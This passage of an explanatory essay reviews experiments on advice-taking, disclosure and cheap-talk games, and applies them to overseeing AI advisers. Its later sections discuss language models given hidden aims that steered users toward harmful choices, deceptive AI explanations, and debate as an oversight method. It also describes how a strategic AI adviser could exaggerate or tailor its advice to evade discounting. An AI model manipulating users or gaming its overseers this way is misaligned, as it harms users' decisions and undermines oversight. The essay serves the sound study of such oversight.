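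Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates when the conflict was undisclosed, and $7.10 above when it was disclosed. Disclosure also raised the estimators' average error from $5.14 to $6.69. But most people underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could do worse as a result.

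A follow-up experiment with 261 people avoided this problem by using local houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers had extra information, such as recent sale prices nearby. Each pair stayed together for four houses, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
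|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Advice minus adviser's private estimate | $1,142 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Average final estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's pay per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Disclosure made estimators more sceptical. The gap between the advice and their estimates grew from about $11,000 to $26,000, but the advice rose by $19,000. Their estimates were slightly but not significantly higher than without disclosure, and their pay fell by more than a third, a statistically significant drop.

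By a rough calculation, the scepticism had little effect. About 57% of the advisers' extra exaggeration, relative to the groups whose advisers earned more for accuracy, passed into estimates without disclosure, and 52% with it. Even if advisers had not responded to the disclosure, it would have lowered the average estimate by less than $2,000.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examine two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. Advisers may exaggerate strategically to offset the discount they expect, as in the theory, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, which is called moral licensing. An AI adviser could exaggerate strategically without anything resembling moral licensing.

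Other researchers have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review experiments in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers had a reputation to protect, recipients could punish bad advice, or professional norms put clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. In some, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so any advice outside it was plainly a lie. By contrast, a doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe that the drug is the best choice, and a bad result seldom proves otherwise.

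Cain is defending earlier findings here, but the distinction is useful for oversight. Disclosure plus penalties may work when a test or a later audit can show that an AI's claim was false, but they offer much less protection when the AI's advice is a defensible judgment.

Cain and Banker also describe a "burden of disclosure", in which people sometimes follow advice they distrust because refusing would reveal their distrust to the adviser. The effect weakens when they can refuse privately, so it is probably small when the adviser is an AI. Competition may protect clients better than disclosure does. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations at stake. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

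### Too much trust in cheap-talk games

Laboratory versions of the cheap-talk game allow a more exact test, because the theory predicts how much a receiver should trust each message. In Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003), a sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by choosing the secret number, while the sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded it by a known amount, called the bias. Partners changed every round.

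| Sender's bias | Correlation of secret number and message: theory / actual | Correlation of message and choice: theory / actual | Receiver's average points: theory / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 110.0 / 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 95.4 / 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 87.4 / 83.7 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 71.6 / 65.8 |

As the theory predicts, senders revealed less and receivers trusted them less as the bias grew. At the largest bias, messages should have been worthless, but senders still told more of the truth than they had to, and receivers trusted them more than they should have. Receivers lost money by listening to the senders, averaging 65.8 points when they could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5.

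The receivers needed to discount the messages more but still use them. When senders with the largest bias said "5", the secret number was 1 in 44% of cases and averaged 3.25. Given the distribution that Cai and Wang report, a receiver who chose 3 after that message would have averaged about 80 points, compared with 70 for one who took it literally.

Players saw the secret number after every round, but Cai and Wang found no clear learning over 31 rounds. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they heard.

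*Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of such experiments, describes over-communication as a persistent theme. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* finds that it also occurs when players write free text, and that senders gain more from this freedom than receivers do. Chatbots also give advice in free text.

Human senders may tell the truth more often than self-interest would lead them to because they dislike lying. If so, people's trust is partly a response to that reluctance, and such trust would be even less appropriate with an AI whose training had rewarded only the result.

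### Is discounting a sensible habit?

These findings suggest that people do not always undervalue advice. A weight of 0.3 is too low for an honest adviser of equal ability but may be too high for a hostile one. In *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, a chapter of an Oxford thesis, Jaquiery (2021) argues that egocentric discounting may be a habit that evolved because some advisers mislead.

Jaquiery simulated populations of 1,000 agents over 100 generations to test whether such a habit could evolve. Each agent makes 60 estimates and combines each with another agent's advice, using a fixed weight that it inherits. Agents with smaller errors tend to leave more offspring, whose weights occasionally mutate. Agents can't learn which advisers are unreliable or reject implausible advice. In one scenario, an adviser occasionally gives an extreme answer on the opposite side of the truth from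 its honest estimate. Jaquiery reports that misleading advice in only 0.6–0.9% of cases was enough for agents to evolve a weight of 70–80% on their own opinion and 20–30% on advice, a split that is common in experiments.

The direction of this result makes sense, but its size is hard to explain. As Jaquiery describes the rule, misleading advice is off by about four times an adviser's usual error. If 0.9% of advice is misleading, the average squared error of advice rises by only about 12%, and the formula for the best weight gives 0.47 instead of 0.5. About one piece of advice in ten would have to be misleading to bring the best weight down to 0.3. The simulated advice may have been more extreme than the description suggests.

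Discounting also evolved without deception. The simulated agents came to favour their own opinions when advice was about 30% noisier than their own estimates, and when honest agents used confidence scales differently. So the simulations show several ways discounting could be useful, but not which of them, if any, explains human behaviour.

An experiment by Soll and Mannes, which Jaquiery discusses, supports the idea that people prefer their own opinion by default. For some questions, the researchers secretly swapped the labels on the participant's first estimate and the advice. People gave more weight to whichever number was labelled as their own. This is hard to explain if, as Yaniv argues, people favour their own estimate because they remember the reasons for it.

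In another chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery tested whether people adjust this default when they hear that an adviser might mislead them. Participants heard that one adviser would always give the best advice it could and that another might sometimes steer them away from the right answer. In fact, both gave honest advice, generated in the same way. Participants placed historical events on a timeline, saw an adviser's answer, rated it as honest, possibly deceptive or deceptive, and then gave a final answer. A second experiment applied the two descriptions to groups of advisers.

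| Weight on advice | One adviser of each kind (17 people) | Groups of advisers (46 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated honest, from a trusted source | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Rated honest, from a suspect source | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Rated deceptive, either source | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The description made people less likely to rate advice from the suspect source as honest, and even when they did rate it as honest, they gave it less weight. Watson and Morgan report a similar response to incentives in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, with competition between adviser and recipient making advice less honest and less influential.

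These experiments confirm that people can adjust to a possible deceiver within minutes, but they don't confirm that everyday discounting comes from an inherited caution, an idea Jaquiery calls a matter of speculation. Two other experiments tested whether people trust advisers more once they know how those advisers use a confidence scale. Neither found this effect, and Jaquiery suspects that the designs were at fault.

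### When two AI sources compete

An adviser trying to steer a decision toward a target needs to know how much weight its advice will get. Liu and Sinchaisri measured this weight in an online game where 69 people, taking part for a university course, acted as city managers. The participants forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme, saw advice and then revised their forecasts. The researchers told them the advice came from the city's own "enterprise AI", a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but had written all of it in advance.

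With a single source, the fitted weight was 0.65 for enterprise AI and 0.55 for both personal AI and the human expert. The 95% intervals were wide (0.42 to 0.79 for enterprise AI), and averaging each person's weight of advice instead reverses the order, giving 0.38 for enterprise AI, 0.41 for personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that people preferred any of the three.

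The fitted weights depend more on rounds in which the advice was far from the person's first forecast. The difference between the two measures therefore suggests that people probably moved a larger share of the distance toward the advice in those rounds. An adviser that exaggerates would benefit from this.

When both AIs gave advice, people put a weight of 0.37 on enterprise AI, 0.28 on personal AI and 0.35 on their own forecast. They had also put 0.35 on their own forecast when they saw enterprise AI alone, so adding the second AI seems to have reduced only the first AI's influence. This comparison is only approximate because the tasks differed between rounds. A second source can thus reduce a biased adviser's influence, but if both have the same bias, the person's own judgment provides no more protection than before.

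People also have to consult the second source. In some rounds, participants could see the personal AI's advice only if they typed in a code within a few seconds. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character one. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in these rounds, and three always did. Their habits were so consistent that a strategic adviser that had observed them for a while could often predict whether they would consult the personal AI, and adjust its advice to match.

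The researchers also tested a well-meaning adviser that manipulates its figures. It knew the right answer and the personal AI's error, and erred by the same amount in the opposite direction so that averaging the two AIs' forecasts equally would give the right answer. Participants' mean error was 24.9 with this advice and 30.3 with unadjusted advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The errors did not cancel because people also used their own forecasts and didn't weight the two AIs equally. An adviser with worse intentions would face the same difficulty unless it knew each person's weights.

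### Language models with hidden aims

Unlike the participants in those experiments, some people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) talked with an AI designed to mislead them. In this randomized trial, 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with a language model. Some chose between products, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem such as a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, which participants rated before and after the conversation. One version of the model was designed to help, a second had a hidden instruction to promote a harmful option, and a third had both that instruction and a list of known psychological tactics.

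| | Helpful AI | AI with a hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden aim increased harmful moves by about 30 percentage points in both areas. For financial decisions, the paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% instead of 28.3% and 61.4%, which would make the effect about 27 points. The list of tactics had no detectable effect on people's choices, so a model doesn't need special skill in manipulation to do this kind of harm.

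Most participants still found the manipulative models helpful. In the financial conversations, 87% said so of the model with only a hidden aim, compared with 97.5% for the helpful one. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about ulterior motives, but some participants mentioned signs of them. In the financial conversations, 13% did so when the model had only a hidden aim and 29% when it also had the tactics, compared with 8% and 10% in the emotional ones. The tactics may therefore have made the financial adviser's motives easier to notice without making people safer overall, though the published comparison doesn't show whether the participants who noticed were the ones who resisted.

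The trial measures the damage an undetected manipulator can do, much as the experiments with planted errors do. Participants had no money at stake and no reason to expect deception, and no group received a warning, so the trial can't show how much a warned overseer would have discounted the same advice.

False explanations can also make wrong verdicts more convincing. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (2025), Danry and colleagues had 589 people judge whether news headlines were true. Deceptive AI explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, and more than wrong verdicts given without an explanation. Participants found explanations less credible when the stated reasons didn't logically support the conclusion, which weakened the deception. Checking the logic therefore gives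 some protection, but it can't catch a valid argument that rests on a false claim.

### One persuasive adviser or two opposed ones

Another possible protection is to give the persuasive adviser an opponent. In a debate, two advisers argue for different answers in front of a judge. In a consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer.

Michael and colleagues (2023) compared debate with consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Human judges answered questions about long stories that they could not read in full, while the advisers could read and quote the text. The consultant argued for the right answer only half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The researchers also compared human and AI advisers, and found signs that judges were more accurate with more skilled debaters but less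 accurate with more skilled consultants. Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without any debate.

More recent results are less uniform. Carro and colleagues' three-turn debates also helped human judges but left them below 60%, while the opposed outputs in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study did not help. Debaters can expose each other's errors over several turns, which isn't possible with two separate statements. But the studies also used different questions, judges and models, so the number of turns may not explain the difference.

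Debate's advantage over consultancy depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Suppose the 74% accuracy with consultancy in the 2023 study was an average of 94% with an honest consultant and 54% with a dishonest one. Debate, at 84%, would then be better only if the consultant was honest less than 75% of the time. If the consultant was mostly honest, switching to debate would give the wrong answer an advocate in every case, and some judges would believe that advocate. The comparison is most relevant where an overseer seriously doubts the adviser, or where a rare dishonest answer would do great harm.

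### Warnings and the cost of suspicion

A warning is easier to provide than a second adviser, but it may have no effect. Cain describes an unpublished experiment with Moore in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the source wanted them to answer too high, some that it wanted them to answer too low, some that the figures were random, and some only that the source might want to influence them. The suggested figures strongly affected the answers, but the warnings made no significant difference. There were about 14 students for each combination of figure and warning, so a moderate effect of the warnings could have gone undetected.

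Jaquiery's participants did respond to a warning, possibly because they had already recorded their own answer and could keep it if they distrusted the advice, whereas Cain and Moore's students had only the suggested figure to start from. Jaquiery also had participants rate the honesty of each piece of advice before using it. If these steps explain the response, a warning to overseers would work better if they recorded their own judgment first, but nobody has compared the two procedures directly.

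The advisers in Jaquiery's experiments were all honest, so the warnings could only do harm. The advice was off by 8 or 9 years on average, and people's first answers by 15 to 19. If the errors were unrelated, the best weight on the advice was roughly 0.75 to 0.85, more than people gave even to the trusted adviser. In the first experiment, advice reduced errors by 9.7 years when it came from the trusted adviser and 6.2 years when it came from the suspect one. In the second, the reductions were 5.0 and 3.3 years. The benefit was about a third smaller with the suspect adviser in both experiments, although neither difference was statistically significant.

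That loss of accuracy could be worth accepting if some of the advice were deceptive. Suppose a deceptive answer would leave a trusting person's estimate 20 years further from the truth than a suspicious person's. If suspicion added 1.7 years of error on each honest answer, as in the second experiment, it would reduce average error if more than about 8% of the advice was deceptive. With an adviser that misleads less often, people would do better without the warning, unless the deceptive cases were unusually harmful.

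Jaquiery's participants were more likely to call advice deceptive when it was far from their own first answer, and this tendency appeared stronger with the suspect sources. But a large gap can also mean that their first answer is badly wrong, so someone who has heard a warning may reject an honest adviser when they most need correcting.
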